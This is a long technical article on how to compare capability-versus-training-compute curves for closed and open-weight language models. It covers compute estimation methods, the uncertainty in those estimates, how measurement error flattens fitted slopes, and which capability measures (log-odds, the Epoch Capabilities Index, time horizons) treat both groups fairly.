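# Comparing how capability scales with training compute in closed and open AI models

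## What the curves show and why closed and open models are compared

Raschka (2026) estimates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the most capable downloadable AI model in early December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched the level a closed model had reached about three months earlier. This time gap doesn't account for how much computation (compute) each side used in training. One can include compute by plotting a measure of each model's capability against its training compute, then fitting one curve to the closed models and another to the downloadable ones. Each capability-compute curve gives the capability to expect at a given level of compute. The difference between the two curves bears on whether downloadable models can stay near the frontier, meaning the most capable models available at a given date.

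### What goes on the chart

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. If the developer publishes the weights, the model is open-weight, and other people can run it on their own machines and alter it. A closed model stays on the developer's servers, and customers use it through an app or a programming interface. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* and note a difficulty in comparing scores, which is that a closed product may combine the model with hidden instructions, filters, web search or other models, and an outsider cannot separate these parts. A closed model's score is therefore a score for the whole product, whereas testers can run an open-weight model on its own.

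Releasing a model's weights does not make it fully open source. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. This also affects the chart, because usually only the developer knows how much text went into training, even though anyone can count the parameters in a downloaded file.

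Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) needed to train a model, depends on both quantities. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gave a rule of thumb that later work still uses. Passing one token (a word or piece of a word) through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes roughly 6 × N × D operations. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is close to the estimate for the open-weight Kimi K2.5 of January 2026 from Epoch AI, a research group with a large database of models. Epoch's estimate for the closed GPT-5, which it marks as speculative, is about eleven times larger. Because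 compute varies this much between models, the horizontal axis is logarithmic, with each equal step to the right multiplying compute by ten.

Two developers can divide the same compute differently between model size and training data. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) reports that Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, beat the 280-billion-parameter Gopher on a wide range of tests with the same compute because it was trained on four times as much data. This led to a rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter. Developers now exceed that ratio on purpose because a small model trained for longer is cheap to run, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. By August 2025, recent open-weight models used about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio of data to parameters, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Exceeding the ratio lowers capability somewhat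 for a given amount of compute. If open-weight developers exceed it by more than closed ones do, their curve will be lower even if they are equally skilled.

The vertical axis shows capability as measured by benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a method for scoring the answers. Some charts use a single benchmark, and others use an index that combines many, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

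Many of the models on the chart belong to model families, which are sets of models that one developer built with the same recipe. Llama 2, for instance, came in versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) condensed the benchmark results of 77 models from 21 families into a few underlying measures of capability. Within a family, the main measure rose almost in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, and the line accounted for over 90% of the variation. This fit is a little less impressive than it sounds, because a family usually has only three to five members and a straight line fits so few points easily. The more useful finding for comparing closed and open models is that families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into capability, so each needs its own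 line, and a single curve for all closed models averages over several of them.

### Why the curve bends

The expectation that more compute makes models more capable rests on scaling laws. These laws first described loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token and which users never see. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls as a power law in compute, with an exponent of about 0.05 when the developer chooses model size well and has enough data. Multiplying compute by ten then multiplies the loss by 10⁻⁰·⁰⁵, or about 0.89, a cut of 11%.

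Newer versions include a floor on the loss, because no model can predict text perfectly. In *Universal scaling law*, Bu, Han and colleagues (2026) write it as L − L\* = α × C^β, where L is the loss, L\* is the part that no amount of training removes, C is the compute, and α and β are constants fitted to small training runs. In one of their fits, β is −0.091, so ten times the compute removes about 19% of the loss above the floor. These returns are steady but small. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, recommends treating a scaling law as a local description, since different training regimes can have different slopes.

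Benchmark accuracy behaves differently from loss because it has limits at both ends. On a four-option test, a model that guesses scores 25%, and no model can score above 100%. Between these limits, accuracy tends to follow an S-curve as the logarithm of compute increases, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then levelling off near the top. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models at 48 compute budgets and found this pattern on common-sense and science questions. They also rescaled multiple-choice scores so that guessing counts as zero. With this change, 62.5% on a four-option test becomes 0.5.

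Two groups of models could share a single S-curve and still appear to have very different slopes on a chart of raw percentages, because one group is further along the curve. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) studied 809 models on one broad knowledge benchmark. It straightened the S-curve by converting each score to log-odds, the logarithm of the score divided by its distance from 100%. Ten times the compute added 0.79 to the log-odds on average, which would raise a model at 50% to 69% but a model at 90% only to 95%.

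### Two lines on one chart

Suppose, with invented numbers, that open-weight models score 110 points on some index at 10²³ FLOP and gain 10 points for each tenfold increase in compute. Closed models score 100 with the same compute but gain 15 points for each tenfold increase.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Open-weight score | Closed score | Closed minus open-weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | 110 | 100 | −10 |
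| 10²⁴ | 120 | 115 | −5 |
| 10²⁵ | 130 | 130 | 0 |
| 10²⁶ | 140 | 145 | +5 |
| 10²⁷ | 150 | 160 | +10 |

The slope of each line is the capability gained per tenfold increase in compute, here 10 and 15, and its height is the capability at a given amount of compute. Because the lines cross at 10²⁵ FLOP, which one is higher depends on the amount of compute. An analyst who had only models below that amount would conclude that open-weight developers had better methods, and one who had only larger models would conclude the opposite.

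The last column shows the vertical gap, which is the difference in capability at equal compute. The horizontal gap, or compute factor, is the ratio of the compute the two groups need to reach the same capability. To reach 145 points, closed models need 10²⁶ FLOP and open-weight models need about three times as much. To reach 160 points, open-weight models need ten times as much compute as closed models. The factor would be the same at every capability level only if the lines were parallel, so a claim that one group is "three times more efficient" assumes parallel lines unless it specifies a capability level.

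Both patterns occur in practice. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older kind of network. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one, so the two lines differ in slope. Removing several later improvements from the transformer shifted its line but left the slope nearly the same. The models tested had at most 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than current ones, so the exact factors may not hold at the frontier. The distinction matters for comparing closed and open models because an advantage that grows with compute gives the most benefit to the developers with the most compute.

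The lines also differ in how far to the right they extend. Suppose the largest open-weight model in the invented example used 10²⁵ FLOP and the largest closed one used 10²⁶. The best models then score 130 and 145, a gap of 15 points, although the two groups are equal at 10²⁵. With ten times more compute, the open-weight developers would gain 10 of those points. The other 5 come from the closed models' steeper slope. Compute may well account for most of the gap at the real frontier too. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance there to the amount of training compute, though their data end in March 2025 and their main analysis rests on one benchmark. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes many open-weight developers as having around a tenth of the compute of the companies at the frontier.

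Release dates also affect the comparison, and the chart does not show them unless somebody marks them. Methods and data improve, so the same amount of compute produces a more capable model each year. In Epoch AI's table, the original GPT-4 of March 2023, a closed model, has an index score of 126 and an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Kimi K2.5, an open model, scores 148 with less than a third of that compute. Nearly three years separate the two models, so the 22-point difference should not be credited to the open weights.

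It is less settled how large the correction for date should be. Mertens and colleagues estimate that matching late-2024 performance in early 2023 would have taken 7.5 times more compute. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) fitted S-curves to the best scores that open-weight models reached at each level of compute. On four of six benchmarks, the curve from one period also fit the next, but on hard mathematics newer models kept scoring above it. Most of the periods lasted only three months, so a slow drift could easily go undetected.

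The lag is a separate measurement of the time between a closed model reaching some capability level and an open-weight model reaching it. Calculating it requires release dates and scores but no compute figures. The lag depends on the height, slope and extent of the curves and on the pace of new methods, so a steady lag of a few months is consistent with many different pairs of curves.

### The two forecasts

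The comparison can help forecast whether rising training costs will end open releases. At a given price of compute, each step to the right costs roughly ten times as much as the one before, and developers who give their weights away have fewer ways to earn the money back. If cost kept open-weight developers at 10²⁵ FLOP while closed developers went on to 10²⁷, the open-weight developers would be 30 points behind with the invented closed slope of 15, or 20 points behind with a slope of 10.

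The other forecast concerns whether frontier models will level off. Even if the line stays straight, progress will slow once compute budgets stop multiplying, and Mertens and colleagues think that frontier progress may slow significantly if compute growth does. Scores can also level off because models are near a benchmark's maximum score or because the slope falls. Only a falling slope would mean that multiplying compute by a given factor improves capability less than it used to.

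Both questions matter to buyers. Mozilla reported that the best open-weight model of September 2026 was three index points behind the closed leader at 60% of the price. That is a good deal for a company only if it can expect a successor to the open model. If frontier models levelled off, paying extra for the closed leader would be harder to justify. For governments, the curves are relevant to who can lead in AI and whether to restrict open releases. According to Mozilla, the US government debated such restrictions in the summer of 2026 and decided against them.

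The gap between closed and open models also matters to people concerned with misuse, because users can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model and the developer cannot recall a file that thousands of people have copied. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, had turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places GLM-5.3, then the strongest open-weight model on Epoch's index of hacking skill, six to seven months behind the closed frontier. Defenders can use this time to find and fix weaknesses with closed models before open models catch up. They would have more time if open releases stopped, and eventually none if progress at the frontier levelled off while open releases continued.

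## Estimating the training compute of each model

Developers seldom publish how much compute they used, so most of the compute values on the chart's horizontal axis are outsiders' estimates. Epoch AI's database covers 3,731 models and has a compute figure for 1,429 of them, or 38%. An analyst can estimate compute by counting the operations that the model's size and training data require, or by working out how much arithmetic the chips did during training.

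### The two standard methods

The operation-counting method estimates training compute as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. If the developer trained on the data more than once, D includes every pass. Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in July 2023, is unusually well documented. It has 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 2 trillion tokens in a single pass, so its estimated training compute is 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP.

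The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by the training time, the peak speed of a chip and the utilisation. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice, which is well below 100% because they spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. Meta reported 1,720,320 chip-hours for this model, on Nvidia A100 chips with a peak speed of about 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Epoch assumed 40% utilisation. With 3,600 seconds in an hour, the estimate is 1,720,320 × 3,600 × (3.12 × 10¹⁴) × 0.40 ≈ 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP.

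The two results are within 10% of each other, which is as close as such estimates get. Epoch AI's *Estimation* puts typical utilisation in large training runs at 30–50%, so an analyst who assumes 40% and knows everything else will be off by at most a third. Other missing details can cause larger errors. The developers of MedBERT, a small medical model, stated that they used one chip for a week but not which number format they used, which alone could change the estimate by a factor of four. Epoch prefers to count operations when it has the information for both methods.

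Many recent models are mixture-of-experts models, which contain many alternative blocks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. For these models, N should count only the active parameters, which are those used for a given token. Kimi K2.5 has a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active. According to *LLM Timeline*, an online catalogue of models, Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens and then on about 15 trillion more. The formula then gives 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to Epoch's figure of 5.8 × 10²⁴. Using all trillion parameters would give 1.8 × 10²⁶, which is 31 times too high and would place Kimi K2.5 above GPT-5 in training compute instead of well below it.

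### Why closed models are harder

Outsiders usually don't know a closed model's parameter count or number of training tokens, and have only indirect evidence about the chips, such as news reports and satellite pictures of data centres. Occasionally a developer discloses some information. After Interconnects published its post *GPT-4.5*, Anthropic told the author that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. This fits Epoch's estimate of 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and rules out the upper part of the range around it.

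Epoch grades its estimates by how far off they could be. Each grade corresponds to an interval that Epoch expects to contain the true value 90% of the time.

| Grade | Possible error either way | Example | Estimate (FLOP) | Interval (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times | Llama 3.1 405B (open-weight) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ to 1.1 × 10²⁶ |
| Likely | 10 times | GPT-4.5 (closed) | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ to 3.8 × 10²⁷ |
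| Speculative | 31 times | GPT-5 (closed) | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 × 10²⁴ to 2.0 × 10²⁷ |

The interval for GPT-5 spans a factor of almost a thousand. Its lower end is less than half the central estimate for Kimi K2.5, so GPT-5 probably, but not certainly, used more compute than Kimi K2.5. The confidence grades are also matters of judgement. Epoch AI's documentation gives GPT-4 as an example of a "speculative" estimate because the estimate relies on secondhand reporting, but Epoch AI's table of models grades the same estimate as "likely". Each grade describes the least certain of three quantities (compute, parameters and data), which is usually compute.

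In that table, the compute figures for open-weight models are mostly rated "confident" or "likely", and those for closed models mostly "likely" or "speculative". Many of the newest models have no figure, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some recent open-weight models, such as Kimi K2.6, also lack one, but an analyst can estimate their compute if the developer states the number of training tokens.

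Compute estimates inferred from benchmark scores are useless for this comparison. When Epoch AI looked for models above 10²⁵ FLOP, it found several whose developers had published too little for a direct estimate. In such cases, Epoch can fit a curve of benchmark scores against compute for models whose compute it knows, then read off the compute that would normally produce the closed model's scores. Suppose a closed developer has better methods and reaches with 10²⁵ FLOP what open-weight developers reach with 10²⁶. If the curve comes from open-weight models, Epoch's method assigns the closed model 10²⁶ FLOP and places it exactly on the open-weight curve, so the closed developer's advantage doesn't appear in the chart. Epoch warns against using these estimates to study how benchmark scores depend on compute, and labels them so that others can filter them out.

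The same circularity can be harder to notice. Alan D. Thompson, who runs the website LifeArchitect, estimates the sizes of closed models partly from their benchmark results. He estimated that Grok-3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, had about 3 trillion parameters, based on its capability and xAI's supply of chips, and Musk later confirmed that number. But such estimates can also be very imprecise. LifeArchitect's page on *GPT-5* gives a range of about 300 billion to 3 trillion parameters.

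### Two figures for GPT-4.5

Compute estimates for the same model can differ widely between sources. Mertens and colleagues estimate that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, took 10²⁷·⁶, or about 4.0 × 10²⁷, FLOP to train. This is ten times Epoch's figure and slightly above the top of Epoch's 90% interval.

The hardware method gives a rough check. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used between 40,000 and 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 16-bit format common in training. Middle values of 63,000 chips and 122 days, with 40% utilisation, give 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Even 100,000 chips running at full speed for 165 days would do only 1.4 × 10²⁷ operations, about a third of the higher figure. Using 8-bit numbers would double the speed, but the total would still fall short. The higher figure is therefore too high unless the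 cluster was much larger or the run much longer than Epoch estimates.

Mertens and colleagues' estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute is higher than Epoch's, possibly because it counts parameters that were not active. They calculate compute as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For large closed models, they take the inputs from LifeArchitect and acknowledge that these are very uncertain. LifeArchitect's *Models Table* gives total parameters, even for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token. It currently lists GPT-4.5 at 4.5 trillion. If GPT-4.5 used about a tenth of its parameters on each token, counting only those would bring the estimate down to Epoch's. OpenAI has not published the design, so this explanation is a guess.

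The disagreement over GPT-4.5's training compute changes the slope. Mertens and colleagues compare GPT-4.5 with Llama 2 70B, which was trained with 10²³·⁹ FLOP, and find a difference of 2.5 in log-odds on their benchmark. By their figures, the models' training compute differs by 3.7 orders of magnitude, so a line through the two points rises by 0.68 per tenfold increase in compute. With Epoch's figure for GPT-4.5, the difference in compute is about 2.7 orders of magnitude and the slope is 0.93, more than a third steeper.

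The effect is larger over a shorter range. GPT-4 has a score of 126 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and GPT-4.5 has 138. A line between them rises by about 9 points per tenfold increase in compute with Epoch's figure for GPT-4.5, and by about 5 with the other. (The two releases are almost two years apart, so neither number is the effect of compute alone.)

A single point matters much less in Mertens and colleagues' regression on 809 models. They also repeated their analysis without the 16 models that depend on LifeArchitect and still found that compute was the main driver of progress at the frontier. But this excludes the large closed models, which are needed to fit a separate curve for closed models. The check therefore supports their conclusion about the field as a whole but does little to show that the closed slope is reliable.

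### Inferring size from memorised text

The amount of famous text a closed model has memorised gives some indication of its size, without the developer's help or benchmark scores. Larger models memorise more of their training data, and almost every developer trains on texts such as *Hamlet* and the Bible. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, gave models fragments of 4 to 24 tokens from 37 famous texts and recorded how often each model supplied the correct next word.

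Nikolić calibrated the method on 19 open-weight models that use all their parameters on every token. When he left each one out in turn and predicted its size from the others, every prediction was within a factor of two. He therefore halves the estimate to get a lower bound. He gets a second lower bound from a statistical test of whether the unknown model recalls the texts better than a model of known size, and keeps the higher of the two.

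The bound was below the true size for all 16 open-weight mixture-of-experts models, but it ranged from 11% to 86% of that size, so no standard multiplier can convert a bound into an estimate. Among the 21 closed models, the lower bounds include 433 billion parameters for Claude Opus 4.6, 405 billion for Gemini 3 Flash and 111 billion for GPT-5.4. A rival method, based on models' answers to factual questions, estimates that one of OpenAI's small models has 137 billion parameters. Nikolić's lower bound of 12 billion is consistent with that estimate. The two methods do conflict over Anthropic's small Haiku models, because the rival method estimates that the newer model is less than half the size of the older one, while Nikolić's bound is higher for the newer model.

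These bounds are more useful for rejecting bad inputs than for placing models on the chart. *Models Table* lists Gemini 3 Flash at 200 billion parameters, half of Nikolić's minimum, so one of the two must be wrong. But the bounds can't supply a value for N in the formula, because they apply to total parameters and N counts only active ones. Nikolić's bound for Kimi K2.5 is 405 billion, which is correct for the whole model but almost 13 times the number of active parameters. Memorisation of famous texts also doesn't show how many tokens the developer used for training.

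### What the count leaves out

The 6 × N × D estimate usually covers only pre-training, the first stage, in which the model learns to predict text. Developers then train the model further, increasingly by reinforcement learning, in which it attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that until about September 2024, most developers used a hundred times more compute for pre-training than for all later training. It cites an estimate that compute for the later stages could then grow tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would match pre-training compute in eight months. Epoch doubted that the pace could last much more than a year.

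Leaving out a second training stage as large as the first would halve the compute estimate, but this moves a model's point on the chart by only 0.3 orders of magnitude, less than the uncertainty in most estimates for closed models. A more serious problem is that reinforcement learning can add far more capability than pre-training with the same amount of compute. In Epoch's table, DeepSeek-V3 has 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and an index score of 133. DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek trained from V3 with reinforcement learning, has 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and a score of 140. R1 gained 7 points with 6% more compute, whereas GPT-4.5 gained 12 points over GPT-4 with 18 times as much. If closed developers adopted these methods sooner or more heavily than open-weight developers, the difference in methods will appear on the chart as greater compute efficiency in closed models.

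Part of R1's gain comes from the compute it uses when answering. R1 is a reasoning model, so it writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it replies. A reply with 20,000 tokens of reasoning takes about forty times as much compute as one of 500 tokens. None of this extra compute appears on the horizontal axis. Testers can often choose how long a model reasons, which may change its score without changing its training compute. Mertens and colleagues excluded ten reasoning models for this reason. When they included these models, progress at the frontier depended somewhat less on training compute, though it was still the largest factor.

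The count also leaves out experiments and failed runs. Epoch estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and training in 2024. At Epoch's price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, the chip numbers above imply that the final run of GPT-4.5 cost around $400 million, or $1.2 billion using the highest value for every input. Most of the money therefore went on experiments and other models. The final run is the right thing to count when charting what a finished training recipe delivers, but it greatly understates what a newcomer would have to spend to compete, unless the newcomer can skip many of the experiments by learning from others' published results.

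A similar question arises with distillation, which trains a student model on the outputs of a stronger teacher model and can make the student more capable than its own compute would suggest. If the student used 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the teacher 5 × 10²⁵, counting the teacher's compute makes the total eleven times larger. Epoch raises this problem without settling it. The student's compute alone better measures how much a follower needs while a teacher is available, but the teacher's should be included when estimating how much it would take to reach the same capability from scratch. Closed developers also distil their own large models into smaller ones, so the same rule has to apply to closed and open models.

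### How errors in compute flatten a slope

Random errors in compute estimates make the fitted slope too small, although they cancel out in the average position of the points. For example, suppose there are six models, two at each of three levels of compute, and their scores rise by exactly 10 points for each tenfold increase in compute. If the analyst underestimates the compute of one model at each level and overestimates the other's by the same factor, the fitted slope will be less than 10 points per tenfold increase.

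| Model | True compute (FLOP) | Score | Estimate, wrong by about 3 times | Estimate, wrong by 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10²⁴ | 120 | 10²³·⁵ | 10²³ |
| B | 10²⁴ | 120 | 10²⁴·⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| C | 10²⁵ | 130 | 10²⁴·⁵ | 10²⁴ |
| D | 10²⁵ | 130 | 10²⁵·⁵ | 10²⁶ |
| E | 10²⁶ | 140 | 10²⁵·⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| F | 10²⁶ | 140 | 10²⁶·⁵ | 10²⁷ |
| **Fitted slope** | **10** | | **7.3** | **4** |

The errors spread the points horizontally without changing the scores, so the same 20-point rise covers a wider range of compute. If the open-weight models had the threefold errors and the closed models had the tenfold errors, an analyst would report slopes of 7.3 and 4 for two groups that are actually identical.

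In general, the fitted slope is the true slope multiplied by V / (V + E), where V is the variance of the true values of log compute and E is the variance of the errors. In the last column, V is 2/3 and E is 1, so the multiplier is 0.4. If the errors follow a bell curve and the models are spread out as in the table, a true slope of 10 would be fitted as about 8.8 if Epoch grades all the estimates "confident", 6.4 if it grades them "likely" and 4.5 if it grades them "speculative". The slope would shrink more for a group whose models are closer together in compute, because V is smaller.

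These numbers are based on the assumption that estimates scatter around the true values. But an analyst with little evidence about a model may use a value typical for its date and developer. The true values then scatter around the estimates, and if the typical value is right on average, the slope is not biased. Published estimates are probably a mixture of the two kinds, so the flattening for closed models is likely real but smaller than the formula gives.

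Systematic errors can shift the line for closed models as well as change its slope. If every compute estimate for a closed model were three times too high, the line would move to the right with the same slope, and closed models would look less efficient than they are. If the overestimate grew with model size, as it would if analysts counted inactive parameters only in the largest models, the slope would also fall. Random error and overestimates that grow with size both make the line too flat, so a finding that closed models gain less from each tenfold increase in compute deserves more suspicion than a finding that they gain more.

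## Choosing a measure of capability that is fair to both groups

Random errors in measured capability do less harm than errors in compute, because they scatter the points up and down but the fitted slope is still right on average. Errors that favour one group are worse. If a measure adds five points to every open-weight model, the open-weight curve is five points too high, and if it adds more to small models than to large ones, the slope is wrong as well.

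### Why raw percentages mislead

Because accuracy follows an S-curve, a percentage point in the middle represents much less progress than one near either end. Log-odds, calculated here with natural logarithms, correct for this. The table shows how accuracy changes when models at five levels each gain 1 in log-odds.

| Score before | Log-odds before | Log-odds after | Score after | Gain in percentage points |
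|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −4.6 | −3.6 | 2.7% | 1.7 |
| 10% | −2.2 | −1.2 | 23.2% | 13.2 |
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 73.1% | 23.1 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 3.2 | 96.1% | 6.1 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 5.6 | 99.6% | 0.6 |

Suppose the best open-weight model scores 50% and the best closed model 90%, and each successor gains 1 in log-odds. The gap in raw scores shrinks from 40 percentage points to 23, so the open-weight models appear to be catching up, even though the gap in log-odds stays at 2.2. On a very hard test, the same gain raises scores of 1% and 10% to 2.7% and 23.2%, so the closed models seem to extend their lead.

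Log-odds, however, magnify noise when scores are near 0% or 100%. The AIME, an American mathematics competition that many developers use as a benchmark, has 30 questions a year. Going from 15 correct answers to 16 adds 0.13 to the log-odds, but going from 28 to 29 adds 0.73, nearly as much as Mertens and colleagues found for ten times the compute on their benchmark. Errors in the answer key also cap the log-odds. If 5% of the official answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores only 95%, which is a log-odds of 2.9. It is safer to leave out tests on which many of the models score below 10% or above 90%.

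### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests

Few tests suit both weak and strong models. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 mini scores 78% on a mock AIME and 19% on FrontierMath, a set of much harder problems. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts such results on one scale, using a method that Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Each model has an ability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

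score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Equivalently, the log-odds of the score equal α × (C − D). A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and each extra point of ability adds α to the log-odds. This α is a property of the benchmark, not the slope of a capability-compute curve. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4. On WeirdML, where α is 0.08, a model needs about 35 more points of ability to go from 20% to 80%. On ARC-AGI, where α is 0.21, it needs about 13. ARC-AGI therefore separates models near 145 sharply but distinguishes poorly among models far above or far below that level.

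The fit has to estimate the models' abilities and the tests' difficulties together, because neither is known beforehand. It can do so because some models have taken several tests. In an invented example, two tests both have a slope of 0.1. Model B scores 90% on the easy test and 50% on the hard one, so the hard test is 22 points more difficult. Model A takes only the easy test and scores 50%, so it is 22 points below B. Model C takes only the hard test and scores 73%, so it is 10 points above B. A and C are therefore 32 points apart, although they have no test in common. In the real data the slopes are also unknown, and the fit needs many such overlaps. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark.

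The ECI fit uses no information about compute, release date or developer, so the index is suitable for the vertical axis. An index built on an assumed relationship with compute would partly reproduce that relationship in the chart.

The scale is arbitrary because the predicted scores stay the same if 10 is added to every ability and difficulty, or if they are all doubled and the slopes are halved. Epoch therefore fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places the other models relative to them. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the current fit uses 59 benchmarks, with published scores for 264 models.

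Each score except those of the two fixed models comes with a 90% credible interval, which has a 90% probability of containing the model's ability if the statistical model is right. Epoch's intervals have changed a good deal. The interval for OpenAI's o3 runs from 144.2 to 154.3 in Epoch AI's table of open and closed models, but from 145.3 to 148.5 in its table of frontier models. The first table also has an interval for GPT-5, which the current method cannot produce, so it probably comes from an earlier fit. The intervals account for noise in the scores and gaps in the data, but not for tuning to the tests or a faulty host, either of which would move the whole interval. Overlapping intervals also don't show that two models are tied, because part of the error may be common to both. Comparing two groups requires the uncertainty of the difference between them.

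Comparing slopes requires a point to mean the same thing everywhere on the scale. Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, so going from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as going from 140 to 150. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that this spacing is determined by modelling assumptions, as it is for IQ. The objection seems right. If another reasonable model of the scores stretched the top of the scale, the slope would rise for whichever group had more models there, which is currently the closed group. The compute factor is less sensitive to the spacing, because the compute each group needs to match GPT-5 stays the same (apart from small changes in the fit) however the points above and below GPT-5 are spaced.

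Whether one number can describe a model is also debatable. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their estimated abilities predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* gives each model four skill scores instead of one. For a chart against compute, though, a single number loses less information than this suggests. Zhang and colleagues reduced six benchmarks to three underlying factors that explained about 95% of the variation, and only one of the three clearly rose with compute.

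The mixture of tests in an index still matters. The same researchers estimate that the best models with 13 billion parameters now reach about 94% on hard competition mathematics but only 52% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge. Good training can bring small models close to a perfect score in mathematics, but scores on MMLU-Pro still depend more on size. If closed developers have the largest models, an index will favour them if it includes many knowledge questions and hide their advantage if it includes a lot of competition mathematics.

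### Time horizons and averaged indexes

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures capability in human working time. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve of the model's success rate against the time people took. The model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The approach resembles the ECI, but it rates a task's difficulty by how long people take rather than by how other models score.

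The two measures largely agree. Ho and colleagues fitted a line between ability and the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models that had both, then checked it on the rest. The line accounted for 85% of the variation. Epoch AI reports that when the ECI came out, a 5-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of the horizon, so the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 would mean tasks about 16 times as long. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because, as the forum essay argues, people write benchmarks with the current models in mind, which could distort both measures in the same way.

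Time horizons are easier to interpret than ECI points. A commenter on the launch post, *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, gives the example of software tasks that would take an expert two hours. But time horizons cover a narrower range of work and fewer models. In Ho and colleagues' data, 20 of the 38 benchmarks had fewer than five models in common with METR's list. Dividing such a list into closed and open-weight models leaves very few points for two curves. An analyst who uses time horizons should plot their logarithm. If one group's horizon goes from 10 minutes to 20 and the other's from 4 hours to 8, both horizons have doubled, but on a linear scale the second group's slope is 24 times as steep.

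The company Artificial Analysis publishes indexes that average scores on a set of tests, and it changes the set from one version to the next. Changing the tests can change the gap between two models as well as their scores. Suppose a closed model scores 90, 80 and 40 on three tests and an open-weight model scores 88, 72 and 25. Their averages are 70 and 62. If a new version replaces the first test with a harder one, on which they score 30 and 10, the averages become 50 and 36. The gap grows from 8 points to 14, although neither model has changed. These averages are fine for ranking models within one version, but a trend line across two versions means very little.

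ECI scores from different fits can't be safely combined, even though the index keeps its scale when benchmarks are added or removed. In an older Epoch AI table, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 142.4 at its best setting and the May 2025 version of the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 scores 139.6, a gap of 2.8 points. In the later table, they score 147.2 and 142.2, a gap of 5.0. An analyst who took Claude's score from the later table and R1's from the older one would get a gap of 7.6.

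### Training on the test task

Developers know which benchmarks their customers and rivals look at, and they can prepare a model for that kind of question without showing it the actual test. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) call this "training on the test task". It includes adding question-and-answer exercises to the pre-training text and choosing that text by its effect on benchmark scores. The researchers don't regard it as cheating, and they distinguish it from contamination, in which test questions get into the training data.

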